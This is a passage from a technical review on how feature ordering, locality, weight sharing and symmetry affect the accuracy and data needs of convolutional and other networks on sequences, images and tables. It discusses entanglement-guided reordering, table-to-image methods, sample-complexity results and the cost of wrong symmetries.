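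Four yes-or-no features a, b, c and d make a small example. Suppose that all 16 combinations are equally likely. Let f(p, q) be 1 if both answers are yes and −1 otherwise, and let the label be f(a, b) · f(c, d). If the columns come in the order a, b, c, d, the two large blocks are {a, b} and {c, d}. In the order a, c, b, d they are {a, c} and {b, d}. These are the rows of the two matrices, without the common factor of 1/16:

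| Answers in the first block | Order a, b, c, d | Order a, c, b, d |
|---|---|---|
| no, no | 1, 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| no, yes | 1, 1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| yes, no | 1, 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| yes, yes | −1, −1, −1, 1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

With the input columns in the order a, b, c, d, every row of the matrix equals the top row or its negative, so the matrix has only one nonzero singular value and its entanglement is 0. In the order a, c, b, d, the four rows are perpendicular and equally long, so the four singular values are equal and the entanglement is ln 4, or about 1.39, the maximum for a 4×4 matrix. A tree can compute the label exactly with width 2 for the first order but needs width 4 for the second.

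Alexander and colleagues prove two statements that link entanglement to accuracy. They scale the data tensor and the tensors that the tree can produce to length 1, and measure the distance from the data tensor to the nearest one the tree can reach. For a task with two classes and a common type of loss, this distance determines how well the network can possibly do. For any tolerance ε up to 1/4:

- If the entanglement across even one canonical partition exceeds ln R + 2ε ln D + 2√(2ε), the distance is greater than ε. Here D is the number of rows or columns of the matrix, whichever is smaller.
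- If the entanglement across every canonical partition is at most ε² ln R / (8N − 12), the distance is at most ε.

They summarise this by calling low entanglement necessary and sufficient for accurate prediction. This is only loosely true, because the two thresholds are very far apart. With 1,024 features encoded as pairs of numbers, a width of 1,000 and a tolerance of 0.1, the network must fail if the entanglement between the two halves of the array is above about 79. It is guaranteed to succeed if the entanglement is below 0.000008 there and across every other partition. Between these values, the network may succeed or fail.

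The necessary condition still excludes some tensors, since a random tensor has an expected entanglement of more than 350 between the halves. Alexander and colleagues also show that any condition based on entanglement alone must leave part of the gap. If all the singular values after the R-th are small, an entanglement of about ln R, here 6.9, is low enough.

The theorem has other limits. Its tree multiplies inputs together, whereas most networks use functions such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The theorem is also only about whether good weights exist, and training on a limited number of examples may not find them. Because the tree has separate weights at every position, the theorem covers locality but not weight sharing.

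Alexander and colleagues therefore tested whether the result carries over to ordinary networks. They trained networks to tell "yes" from other words in Speech Commands, a collection of recordings of single spoken words. Each recording was a sequence of 4,096 numbers, and they swapped up to 4,000 random pairs of positions, applying the same swaps to every recording. As the number of swaps rose, the average entanglement rose and accuracy fell for a convolutional network, for S4 (a type of recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step) and for a transformer whose tokens attend only to nearby tokens. Three convolutional networks showed the same pattern on black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the swaps affect both quantities and almost any measure of disorder would have tracked the accuracy.

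### Searching for a better order

The theorem suggests finding the column order with the lowest entanglement across the canonical partitions, then training on the data in that order. There are too many orders to try them all, so Alexander and colleagues work from the top of the tree down. They would split the features into two equal halves with as little entanglement between them as possible, then split each half the same way until every block holds one feature. However, even one such split takes too long to compute exactly.

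They replace entanglement with a quantity that is easier to compute, the sum of the absolute correlations between every feature on one side of the split and every feature on the other. Finding the best split is then a known graph problem. Each feature is a node, each pair of features is linked with a weight equal to their absolute correlation, and the task is to cut the graph into equal halves while cutting as little weight as possible. The exact solution still takes too long to compute for large graphs, but standard software finds good approximate cuts. On the Speech Commands data, this sum had a correlation of 0.974 with the entanglement.

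Suppose a table stores four columns in the order A, B, C, D. The correlation is 0.9 between A and C, 0.8 between B and D, and 0.1 between every other pair. If the columns are split into {A, B} and {C, D}, the correlations between the two groups add up to 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.9. Splitting them into {A, D} and {B, C} gives the same total. Splitting them into {A, C} and {B, D} gives 0.4, so the algorithm uses that split, and the new order is A, C, B, D.

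The correlations leave out the label, which entanglement was used to account for. In the yes-or-no example, all 16 combinations are equally likely, so every correlation is zero, and so is the total across any cut. The algorithm therefore cannot distinguish a, b, c, d from a, c, b, d, although one has an entanglement of 0 between its halves and the other the maximum. The shortcut works only when features that matter in combination are also correlated.

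### How much the new order recovered

In the paper's hardest test, networks had to identify the word spoken in Speech Commands recordings of 2,048 numbers each, all scrambled by the same random permutation. Alexander and colleagues compared their cuts with IGTD, an earlier method for arranging columns as an image, which they adapted to sequences. The table shows accuracy on test recordings.

| Order of the features | Convolutional | S4 | Local attention |
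|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.8% | 69.6% | 48.1% |
| Scrambled | 5.5% | 9.4% | 7.8% |
| Scrambled, then IGTD | 5.7% | 12.8% | 7.0% |
| Scrambled, then correlation cuts | 18.0% | 30.1% | 12.9% |

The cuts tripled the convolutional network's accuracy but recovered only 12.5 of the 54.3 points it had lost. The improvement was much larger in a version with 50,000 features per recording, from 15.0% to 65.6% for a convolutional network and from 18.2% to 82.2% for S4. This version used the full training set instead of a fifth of it. It was probably also easier to unscramble, because interpolation had stretched the recordings from 16,000 numbers to 50,000, making neighbouring entries nearly identical. On scrambled CIFAR-10 photographs, the cuts raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 35.1% to 38.2%.

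Alexander and colleagues suspect that the unrecovered part has to do with translation invariance, which lies outside their theory. The structure of the tree supports this, because swapping the two halves of any block reorders the features but leaves every canonical partition the same. A tree over N features allows N − 1 such swaps, so 2ᴺ⁻¹ orders have identical scores. In a recording with 2,048 entries, swapping the two halves moves the neighbouring entries 1,024 and 1,025 to opposite ends of the array. Swapping the halves of some small blocks but not others makes time run backwards in some places and forwards in others. The features stay in the right blocks, but a filter that responds to a rising tone in one place would respond to a falling tone in another.

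For tables, the baseline is a random column order. The results below compare the convolutional network with XGBoost on three standard benchmarks. XGBoost combines many small decision trees, each of which tests one column at a time, so column order doesn't affect it.

| Table | Random order | IGTD | Correlation cuts | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dna | 82.5% | 87.4% | 91.2% | 96% |
| semeion | 77.7% | 78.9% | 80.0% | 91% |
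| isolet | 91.0% | 92.0% | 92.5% | 95.2% |

The new order helped on all three, although on semeion the gain of 2.3 points is not much more than the variation between runs. It never brought the convolutional network level with XGBoost, and the network now also faces stronger competition from models pre-trained on large numbers of tables. One of these, TabPFN v2, often beats heavily tuned tree ensembles on tables of up to 10,000 rows, according to *VT-Bench* (2026). Alexander and colleagues recommend their method for tables with so many columns that fully connected networks become impractical, and do not claim record results.

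These three tables are also unusually favourable because their data had a natural order before being stored as tables, unlike a table of patients' ages, incomes and blood pressures. The dna table encodes stretches of 60 letters of DNA, semeion consists of scanned handwritten digits, and isolet holds measurements from recordings of spoken letters. The random baseline hid this order.

### Recovering the layout of an image

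Correlations can reveal far more than which features belong in the same block. In *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images* (2007), Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues asked whether the original position of each pixel could be worked out from images with scrambled pixels. LeCun and Denker had conjectured in 1992 that the layout of an image contained too much information to learn from examples.

The method starts from the correlation ρᵢⱼ between the brightness of pixels i and j, and converts it into a distance:

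Dᵢⱼ = √(−ln |ρᵢⱼ|).

A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.32, and a correlation of 0.1 gives 1.52. The distance uses the absolute value of the correlation because pixels on either side of an edge often have opposite brightness, so a strong negative correlation also suggests that two pixels are close.

These distances are only reliable for nearby pixels, since a very weak correlation hardly distinguishes a pixel 10 places away from one 20 places away. The Isomap algorithm avoids this problem by linking each pixel to its four nearest neighbours and measuring every longer distance as the length of the shortest path along the links. It then places the pixels on a plane so that their spacing matches these distances as closely as possible.

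Le Roux and colleagues tried to recover the positions of shuffled pixels from their correlations, using photographs of toys against cluttered backgrounds, reduced to 27×27 pixels. The root-mean-square error in position was 9.25 pixels with 10 images, 1.68 with 100, and 1.13 with 2,000. A permutation contains little information to learn. Specifying the order of 400 pixels takes about 2,900 bits, less than half a kilobyte, while a set of 729-pixel images provides a correlation for each of 265,356 pixel pairs.

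The recovered image may be rotated or mirrored, because correlations contain no information about left and right. This hardly matters for a convolutional network, since mirroring a photograph keeps the same neighbours at the same distances and mirrors all of its edges in the same way. Isomap restores the geometry that a shared filter needs, whereas the nested cuts only determine which features share a block.

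Le Roux and colleagues' method succeeds because the data already had a geometry and because they assumed it was two-dimensional. It also succeeded on spectrograms of blues recordings, where time and frequency form a real grid. They left open whether such a layout would be useful for other kinds of data.

### Turning tables into images

Since 2019 many researchers have tried arranging the columns of tables into images so that they can use convolutional networks on them, including networks already trained on photographs. The methods differ mainly in how they assign columns to pixels.

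*DeepInsight*, by Sharma, Vans and colleagues (2019), treats each column of a table as a point whose coordinates are its values in all the examples. *Zero inflated high dimensional compositional data with DeepInsight* describes the steps. A technique such as t-SNE, which places similar points close together on a plane, gives each column a position. The program finds the smallest outline that contains all the points, rotates it to fit a rectangular frame, and divides the frame into pixels. Each row of the table then becomes an image, with the value of each column as the brightness of its pixel. If several columns fall on the same pixel, some information is lost.

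REFINED (Bazgir, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, *Representation of features as images with neighborhood dependencies*) also places columns on a plane so that the distances between them match their dissimilarities. It then repeatedly adjusts their positions, with the constraint that no two columns share a pixel, as described in *Federated learning framework integrating REFINED CNN and Deep Regression Forests*.

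IGTD ranks all pairs of columns from most to least similar and all pairs of pixels from nearest to farthest, then swaps the columns' positions until the two rankings agree as well as possible. On a 2×2 grid, four pairs of pixels are side by side and two are diagonal, so the two least similar pairs of columns should go on the diagonals. *TablEye* (2023) aligns column distances with pixel distances in the same way. *LM-IGTD* (2024) extends IGTD to tables that have few columns or mix numbers and categories, and generates additional columns by adding noise.

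A flat image can only represent these similarities approximately. At most three points on a plane can be the same distance from each other, so ten equally correlated genes cannot all be equally close neighbours.

Other methods learn the arrangement during training. In a *soft ordering* network, a fully connected layer first turns the columns into a longer list of numbers, which a convolution then treats as a sequence. Each number is a weighted sum of all the columns, so the layer can learn to put any mixture of columns in any place, and the original order no longer matters. It can also copy a column to several places and rescale it, which makes the inputs better suited to a shared filter. With 28 columns and a list of 256 numbers, this layer has 7,168 weights, many times more than a typical filter. If such a network does well, the fully connected layer may be the reason, so the natural comparison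 is with a fully connected network of the same size. HACNet, which *LM-IGTD* cites, similarly trains the table-to-image converter and the convolutional network together.

### Did the arrangement earn the gain?

A good result from one of these methods does not show that the arrangement helped, because the network might have done just as well with the columns in random positions. Checking this requires a control with a random arrangement, which many studies lack. *Image Classifiers for Network Intrusions* (2021), which turned records of network connections into small pictures, acknowledges that neighbouring pixels had no obvious relationship and recommends testing a shuffled order in future work.

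*VG-TIE* (Chushig-Muzo, López-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with eight others, including DeepInsight, IGTD and TINTO (which also blurs each column over the surrounding pixels). Every method was tested with the same small convolutional network on six tables of 195 to 4,601 examples each. The results show which method works best with that network, but not whether any of them beats a random layout, because none of the nine is random.

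*Tab2Visual* (2025) varied the arrangement on a table of satellite measurements with 37 columns, drawing the columns in 1 to 16 rows and training the same network on each version. One or two rows worked best, and 16 rows reduced both of its accuracy measures by about 10%. Part of this difference may come from the shapes of the drawn features, which change with the number of rows, rather than from which columns are neighbours.

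*Novel applications of Convolutional Neural Networks in the age of Transformers* presents DeepMapper, which keeps the columns in their existing order and gives each one a pixel. The paper criticises DeepInsight's layout step for adding computation, possibly discarding information, and making predictions harder to trace to single columns, since several can share a pixel. If the existing order is arbitrary, though, DeepMapper's network is in the same position as Ivan's, which did slightly worse than a fully connected network on shuffled images.

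Gene-expression data are the most common test case for these methods. Each sample records the activity of thousands of genes, but there are usually only a few hundred samples. The review *Machine Learning Methods for Cancer Classification Using Gene Expression Data* lists convolutional networks that distinguish tumours with a precision of 98% or more, including one that first converts the data into images. These figures don't show that convolution helps, since other methods can also tell tumour types apart fairly easily. In *Transfer learning with convolutional neural networks for cancer survival prediction*, López-García, Jerez and colleagues (2020) summarise an earlier comparison on more than 30 gene-expression data sets. In that comparison, convolutional networks were among the worst methods on most of the data sets, and fully connected networks were the most accurate overall.

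López-García and colleagues took on a harder task, predicting whether a lung cancer would progress within 230 days. They arranged the genes using KEGG, a public database that groups genes by function. They divided a 175×175 image into rectangles for the four main categories, then into 45 smaller groups, then into single genes. Genes with several functions appear several times, so 7,509 genes fill 17,723 places. They trained each network first on 7,707 samples from other cancers and then on 855 lung samples. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient whose cancer progressed than to a random patient whose cancer did not.

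The convolutional network scored 0.733, and a fully connected network given the genes as a plain list scored 0.709. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the arrangement, because the networks differ in design as well as input. The gap is also small, at 0.024, and only about 77 of the 855 patients (9%) had progressed. López-García and colleagues report p < 0.001, but they calculated it from 50 test results on overlapping groups of the same patients, so it overstates the certainty. The layout also contains knowledge about the genes that the fully connected network never received, and some of the gain may come from this knowledge rather than from convolution.

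Sokač, Kjær and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial transformation of multi-omics data unlocks novel insights into cancer biology*, compared four layouts of the same genetic data from about 2,300 tumours of six cancer types. The layouts were a 198×198 square filled with genes in chromosomal order, a grid with one long row per chromosome, a square with randomly placed genes, and a flat list in random order. In the table, higher is better for the first two tasks, and lower is better for the other two, which give prediction errors.

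| Task | Chromosome order, square | Chromosome order, rows | Random square | Random list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metastasis (AUC) | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Cancer type (F1 score) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Patient's age (error) | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Chromosomal instability (error) | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The square in chromosome order scored highest in every comparison, and Sokač and colleagues conclude that the spatial connections between genes matter. The other layouts' results make this less convincing. The layout with one row per chromosome also keeps neighbouring genes together, yet it did hardly better than the random square at predicting metastasis, and a randomly ordered list nearly matched the best layout. Differences in the shape of the input may explain as much as the order of the genes. All the scores also come from a single split of the data, and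 Sokač and colleagues used the quarter held out for testing to decide when to stop training. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.83 instead of 0.87 for predicting metastasis with the winning layout, a difference as large as that layout's lead over the random list.

The best evidence that rearranging features can itself help comes from Alexander and colleagues, who changed the order of the features and kept the network the same. The gains on tables were real but mostly small, and XGBoost, which ignores column order, did better on all three tables.

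### Why rearranging cannot create translation symmetry

A convolutional layer assumes that nearby columns are related and that the same filter is useful at every position. Reordering the columns can help only with the first assumption, by bringing related columns together. Sharing weights across positions makes sense only if the columns play similar roles.

This can be stated exactly. Let f(x) be the correct label of a row x, P the permutation that rearranges the columns, and S a shift by one place, with the last entry moving to the front. The network receives z = Px, and the correct label for z is g(z) = f(P⁻¹z). The rearranged task is invariant to shifts if g(Sz) = g(z), which is the same as

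f(P⁻¹SPx) = f(x).

If P rearranges the columns and S shifts them cyclically by one place, then P⁻¹SP is a permutation of the original columns that moves each column's value to another column, in a single cycle through all of them. The rearranged task has translation symmetry only if the original task was already unchanged by this permutation, so rearranging the columns can reveal a symmetry but not create one.

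A scrambled recording approximately satisfies this condition, because a word spoken slightly later is still the same word, and the right permutation turns the cycle through the scrambled positions back into a shift in time. In a medical table, any such cycle would move the patient's age into a column with a different meaning, such as income or blood pressure, so no reordering of the columns helps.

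A shared filter can benefit from locality alone. If neighbouring columns have a strong positive correlation, they are partly repeated measurements of the same thing, and a filter with equal weights averages out some of their noise wherever it is applied. If two neighbours have a strong negative correlation, equal weights cancel their shared signal, and the network needs a filter like (1, −1) in another channel. The benefit of averaging may explain why researchers often apply these methods to gene activity data, which contain thousands of overlapping measurements. Averaging helps little in a table with ten columns that each measure something different.

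For a rearranged table, the theorem of Alexander and colleagues suggests a locally connected network with separate weights at each position, which would assume only locality. They did not test such a network. The convolutional network, S4 and the local transformer in their experiments all reuse the same weights along the whole sequence.

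## How much data does the right symmetry save, and what does the wrong one cost?

The *sample complexity* of a learner is the number of training examples it needs to reach a given error. Comparing it across convolutional, locally connected and fully connected networks shows how many examples locality and weight sharing each save.

### A pattern hidden in one of k patches

*Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison on an artificial task for which both assumptions are exactly right. Each input is a list of kd numbers, divided into k patches of d numbers. One patch, picked at random, contains a fixed pattern multiplied by the label y, which is either 1 or −1. The other patches contain zeros, and independent random noise of variance σ² is added to every number. The learner does not know the pattern and has to predict y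 wherever the pattern appears, much as a classifier has to recognise a cat anywhere in a photograph.

Each of the three networks has k hidden units and outputs the sum of their responses, after a threshold sets the weak ones to zero. In the fully connected network, each unit has a weight for each of the kd input numbers. In the locally connected network, each unit has weights only for its own patch, and in the convolutional network, the units also share the same d weights. The table gives the number of examples each network needs, leaving out σ², constants and logarithms. The last column is for a 224×224 greyscale picture cut into 16×16 patches.

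| Network | Weights | Examples needed | k = 20, d = 20 | k = 196, d = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | k²d | at least k²d | 8,000 | 9,834,496 |
| Locally connected | kd | at least kd, at most k(k + d) | 400 to 800 | 50,176 to 88,592 |
| Convolutional | d | at most k + d | 40 | 452 |

These numbers are only meaningful relative to each other because of what the bounds leave out. The proofs also assume that the noise variance shrinks slightly faster than 1/k as the number of patches, k, grows.

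A fully connected network needs more data by a factor of k for each of two reasons. It has to find out which inputs belong together in a patch, and it has to learn the pattern separately for each patch. A locally connected network has the patches built in, so only the second factor remains. A convolutional network avoids both, since every example helps to train the same d weights. The guaranteed saving is kd/(k + d) at each step, from fully to locally connected and from locally connected to convolutional. That is 10 for the smaller case in the table and 111 for the larger. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the k in the sum k + d to their analysis of gradient descent. Without that term, each step would save a factor of k.

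The proof splits the task into k smaller tasks, one for each patch where the pattern can appear. Only about one example in k helps with a given patch. To learn that patch alone, a fully connected network needs on the order of kd examples and a locally connected one on the order of d. These smaller tasks are a better model than the full task for a rearranged table, where related columns are neighbours but each group of columns stays in its place. Locality can still save a factor of about k there, but weight sharing has no repeated pattern to use.

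Experiments with 10 or 20 patches of 10 or 20 numbers fit the theory. The locally connected network needed 10 to 20 times as many examples as the convolutional one to reach a similar test error. Lahoti and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating from training sets of up to 500 examples, that the fully connected network needs at least 10 to 20 times as many as the locally connected one. They also searched for the smallest training set that brought a network within 0.03 of the best possible loss. The size of that set grew in proportion to d for both the convolutional and the locally connected network. It grew about linearly with k for the convolutional network and between linearly and quadratically for the locally connected one.

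### Why a fully connected network is indifferent to rotations

The lower bounds for the fully connected network depend on how it trains. The shuffled-pixel experiments showed that reordering the features of every example in the same way makes no difference to it. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, show that under standard training the same holds for every rotation of the inputs, including reflections and reorderings. A rotation replaces the features with mixtures of them. For example, rotating standardised age and income by 45 degrees gives the columns (age + income)/√2 and (income − age)/√2. The new table holds the same information, but its columns no longer have simple meanings.

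The argument compares two networks during training. One starts with first-layer weight matrix A₀ and trains on the original inputs x, so its first layer initially computes A₀x. The other starts with first-layer weight matrix A₀Uᵀ, where U is the rotation, and trains on the rotated inputs Ux. All other weights start out equal in the two networks.

1. The first layers agree at the start, because A₀UᵀUx = A₀x. All later layers therefore agree too.
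2. If the first network's gradient for these weights is Δ, the second network's is ΔUᵀ.
3. After one step of size η, the weights are A₀ − ηΔ and (A₀ − ηΔ)Uᵀ, which differ by the same factor Uᵀ as before.

The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the two networks end up with identical predictions. The starting weights are usually drawn independently from one bell curve, which makes A₀Uᵀ exactly as likely as A₀. So on average, the network learns the rotated data as well as the original. This still holds with momentum and a penalty on squared weights. The optimisers Adam and AdaGrad adjust each weight's step size separately, so with them it holds only for reorderings and changes of sign.

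A learner that does equally well on all rotated versions of a task has to be able to learn every one of them, which takes more data. Li, Zhang and Arora give a simple example. Each input has d entries, all zero except one, which is 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that entry. After fewer than d/2 training examples, at least half of the positions have never held the nonzero entry. A rotation-indifferent learner's prediction can depend on a new input only through its inner products with the training inputs, and these are all zero when the nonzero entry is in an unused position. The learner therefore treats 1 and −1 there alike and is wrong half the time on such inputs. With 1,000 entries, its error is still at least 25% after almost 500 examples.

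A convolutional network with a single weight, followed by a sum over positions, can learn this task from one example. The column order doesn't matter, because a filter of width one doesn't combine neighbouring columns. The saving in data comes entirely from weight sharing, which suits this input even without a natural order because all the positions play the same role.

In another of their tasks the features have different roles. The target is Σ αᵢxᵢ², where the xᵢ are independent Gaussian features and the coefficients αᵢ are unknown. For a relative error of ε, a rotation-indifferent learner needs at least

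(1 − ε) · d(d + 3)/2 − 1

examples, while d examples are enough for a suitable two-layer convolutional network. With 100 features and an error of 10%, that is 4,634 against 100. The requirement is quadratic because the learner has to work out which directions in the data matter, and a rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free angles. The convolutional network can again use a filter of width one, which squares each feature on its own, followed by a layer with a separate weight for each feature. Column order is irrelevant here too. The network gains by keeping the features apart, and a wider filter would first have to learn to ignore the neighbours.

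Li, Zhang and Arora also tested a task of this kind on 32×32 images with three colour channels, where the label was whether the first channel had a larger sum of squares than the second. Convolutional networks consistently beat fully connected ones, both on CIFAR-10 photographs and on images of independent random noise. Pixel order is meaningless in the noise images, so shuffling every image's pixels in the same way would not have changed the convolutional network's results on average.

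Their last task does depend on neighbours. Each input is a row of d pixels that wraps round at the ends. All the pixels are black except two white ones, and the learner has to say whether these are adjacent or separated by one pixel. Any learner that is unaffected by reordering the pixels, including a fully connected network trained with Adam, needs at least d/10 examples to bring its expected error down to 25%. If no training example has a white pixel near a new pair, some reordering leaves all the training data unchanged but turns an adjacent pair into a separated one, so the learner has no basis for telling them apart. A convolutional network needs only log₂(1/δ) + 2 examples to reach zero error with probability 1 − δ. With 1,000 pixels and δ = 1%, these figures are 100 and 9. Scrambling the pixels would remove the convolutional network's advantage.

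### Trees, neural networks and the columns of a table

A learner for tabular data should be invariant to column order but not to rotation, which mixes the columns together. Columns such as age and weight have individual meanings, and usually only some of them are relevant. Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that the number of examples a rotation-invariant learner needs can grow at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features. To discard those features, the learner first has to find the original columns among all their possible mixtures. Decision trees don't need this step because they test one column at a time.

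In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared tree ensembles, such as random forests and XGBoost, with neural networks on 45 tables with at most 10,000 training rows. They tried about 400 settings of each method on each table. The tree ensembles did better no matter how many settings were tried, including on tables that contained only numbers.

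To test the explanation, they applied a random rotation to the features of each table. The ranking reversed, with neural networks now above the trees. Rotation affected every model except their ResNet, which is a fully connected network with shortcut connections and no convolutions. Boosted trees lost little accuracy without the least important half of the columns, so many columns carried almost no information. As Ng's result predicts, removing such columns narrowed the gap between the trees and the ResNet, and adding columns of random noise widened it.

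Rotation explains only part of the gap. When Grinsztajn and colleagues smoothed the training labels, so that similar rows had similar labels, the trees became markedly less accurate while the neural networks hardly changed. The trees had evidently been using abrupt jumps in the data that the networks were not learning, which is a separate difference in inductive bias.

Since then, the pre-trained TabPFN v2 has come to beat tree ensembles often on small and medium-sized tables, according to *VT-Bench*. *TabPFN* (2022), the paper on the first version, includes a rotation test. Boosted trees were highly sensitive to rotation. TabPFN was less sensitive but still did better on the original columns, whereas rotation makes no difference to a fully connected network. The paper also links TabPFN's losses on tables with many uninformative columns to this partial insensitivity. The trees' lead in 2022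 was thus over particular neural networks, and one with a different bias has since overtaken them. Neither result supports convolution across columns, which breaks the rotation symmetry but replaces it with an unjustified assumption about neighbours.

### What a correct symmetry is worth

Suppose now that the task really has a symmetry, as a graph does when someone renumbers its nodes. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, calculated how much data a learner saves by having the symmetry built in. They analysed kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts the value for a new input from its similarity to each training input and penalises complicated solutions. Mathematicians call the set of transformations that leave the answer unchanged a *group*. If the group is finite and has |G| members, the error is proportional to

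(σ² / (|G| n))^(s / (s + d/2)),

where n is the number of examples, σ² is the noise in the labels, d is the dimension of the input and s measures how smooth the target function is, roughly by how many derivatives it has. Since |G| and n appear only as a product, each example counts for |G| examples. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove that no other method can do better on the hardest target of this kind, apart from a constant factor.

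| Input | Transformations | Each example counts for |
|---|---|---|
| Image of 28×28 pixels | shifts, with the edges wrapped round | 784 |
| Set of 10 items | reorderings | 3,628,800 |
| Graph with 10 nodes | renumberings | 3,628,800 |

For a matrix of 10 users' ratings of 10 films, whose rows and columns can be reordered independently, the same rule gives 10! × 10!, or about 13 trillion. The group of shifts is very small in comparison, so even where a convolutional network's shift symmetry is right, it saves far less data than the symmetry of a graph.

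These factors apply only under the theorem's assumptions, which include a target that is exactly invariant and smooth. Smoothness matters a great deal when the input has many dimensions. The adjacency matrix of a graph with 10 nodes and weighted links has 100 entries, so d = 100. If the smoothness s is also 100, the exponent is 2/3, and building in the symmetry divides the error by about 23,600. If s is 2, the exponent is 1/26, and the symmetry divides the error by only 1.8. Each example still counts as 3,628,800 examples, but the error falls very slowly as data is added.

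According to *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021), which studied similar methods, the gain approaches the size of the group only as the number of examples grows large.

Linear models show how much smaller it can be. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, start from the fact that averaging any predictor's outputs over all the transformed versions of an input makes it invariant. If the task is invariant and transformed inputs are equally likely, averaging lowers the expected squared error by exactly the size of the part it removes. For ordinary least squares on n examples with d independent Gaussian features, where n is greater than d + 1, the reduction is

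σ² · q / (n − d − 1),

where q is the number of free weights that the symmetry eliminates. If the task is invariant to reordering the features, all the weights must be equal, so q = d − 1.

With 28 features, 100 examples and σ² = 1, the error above the unavoidable noise is 28/71, or 0.39. Averaging over reorderings, a group with 28! members, reduces it 28-fold to 1/71, or 0.014. If the symmetry is instead that the sign of one feature doesn't matter, the group has two members and eliminates only one weight, so the error falls only to 27/71, or 0.38. Doubling the number of examples would reduce it to 28/171, or 0.16. For a linear model, then, the number of weights that the symmetry eliminates determines the gain, and the size of the group can overstate or understate it.

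### When the symmetry is wrong

If an input and its transformed versions have different correct answers, an invariant model must get some of them wrong, no matter how much data it has. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) calculates the smallest possible error. It divides the inputs into *orbits*, which are sets of inputs that the transformations turn into one another. An invariant classifier does best by giving every orbit its most probable label, and its error is then the total probability of the inputs whose correct label differs from the one given to their orbit.

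In their small example, two inputs in the same orbit have different labels and probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, and the remaining inputs have no conflicts. The same numbers could describe a table of patients with two yes-or-no columns, "smokes" and "exercises", where 40% smoke and don't exercise, and are at high risk, while 30% exercise and don't smoke, and are at low risk. A model that is invariant to swapping the columns must give (yes, no) and (no, yes) the same prediction. The most accurate prediction it can make for both is high risk, which is wrong for 30% of all patients. The remaining 30% answered yes to both or no to both, so swapping the columns doesn't change their rows.

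When the target is a number, an invariant model minimizes squared error by predicting the mean target of each orbit, and the error that remains is the variance of the targets within the orbit. If two equally likely inputs in one orbit have targets 2 and 10, the best prediction is 6, which gives a squared error of 16 on each.

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on printed digits, using a network that is invariant to quarter turns and reflections. Half a turn makes a 6 into a 9, so the network should misclassify half of the 6s and 9s and reach at most 90% accuracy. It reached 92.5%, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary convolutional network. Exceeding 90% does not contradict the theorem, because that limit assumes a turned 9 is identical to a 6, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the two differ slightly in some fonts. As the theory predicts, the errors were concentrated in the 6s and 9s.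 Accuracy was 63% on the 6s, 76% on the 9s, and more than 93% on every other digit.

A transformed input may also be one that never occurs. Swapping a patient's age and income, in raw units, gives an age of 41,000 and an income of 52. Wang and colleagues call this case *extrinsic*. It imposes no minimum error, since each orbit contains only one real input, and a model could in principle recognise the columns by their ranges. But standardising the columns, a common step before training a neural network, removes this clue. Afterwards, (1.2, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.2) may both represent real patients with different labels, in which case the minimum error returns.

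Even an extrinsic symmetry can make a task much harder to learn. In one of their experiments, a simulated robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The network controlling it was equivariant to mirroring, so it could tell left from right only by the shade of grey on each side of the workspace. Ten greys were numbered, and the left side's shade was chosen at random from the odd-numbered ones and the right side's from the even-numbered ones. This network succeeded in 71.5% of the tests, while an ordinary convolutional network, which could distinguish left from right directly, succeeded in 99.5%.

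### Why convolution on a table seldom has an error floor

A strictly shift-invariant network can have such a minimum error on a table. If the rows (yes, no, no) and (no, yes, no) have different labels, a network that wraps the row round at its ends and finishes with global pooling gives both the same output. Most convolutional networks are less strict, and many end in a fully connected layer with a separate weight for every position in the last feature map, so the output can depend on which column a value came from. The convolutional layers before it can pass their input on unchanged, using filters with weights (0, 1, 0), and leave the fully connected layers to compute the whole function. Pooling between the layers can still discard values that the task requires. However, Kayhan and van Gemert showed that the borders of the array provide information about position even in a network that ends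 in global pooling.

Such a network can usually still learn the correct function, but the wrong assumption means it needs more data to do so. No theorem gives the extra amount for tables, because Lahoti and colleagues and Li, Zhang and Arora chose tasks that suit convolution. The nearest measurement is Ivan's on shuffled images, where the convolutional layers lowered accuracy by at most 2 points.

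A network needs more data when it lacks a correct symmetry, just as it does when it assumes a wrong locality. For graphs with m nodes, Tahmasebi and Jegelka's result suggests that a convolutional or fully connected network may need up to m! times as much data as a network with the symmetry built in.

Training error helps to distinguish a network with the wrong symmetry from one that needs more data. If a built-in symmetry treats two training examples with different labels as the same, the network cannot fit both, however long it trains. By contrast, the convolutional networks that Zhang and colleagues trained fitted the CIFAR-10 training set even when the pixels of each image were shuffled with a different permutation. If a network fits its training data and does badly only on new examples, its design may still be a poor match for the task, but more data should help.

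## How can a network be made to respect permutations?

A network without the symmetry of an exchangeable axis has to learn from examples that the order of the items doesn't matter. One way to avoid this is to build the network from layers that have the symmetry whatever their weights, just as convolutional layers have shift symmetry. The alternative is to keep an ordinary network and either change its input or combine its outputs for several orders.

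### The layer that commutes with every reordering

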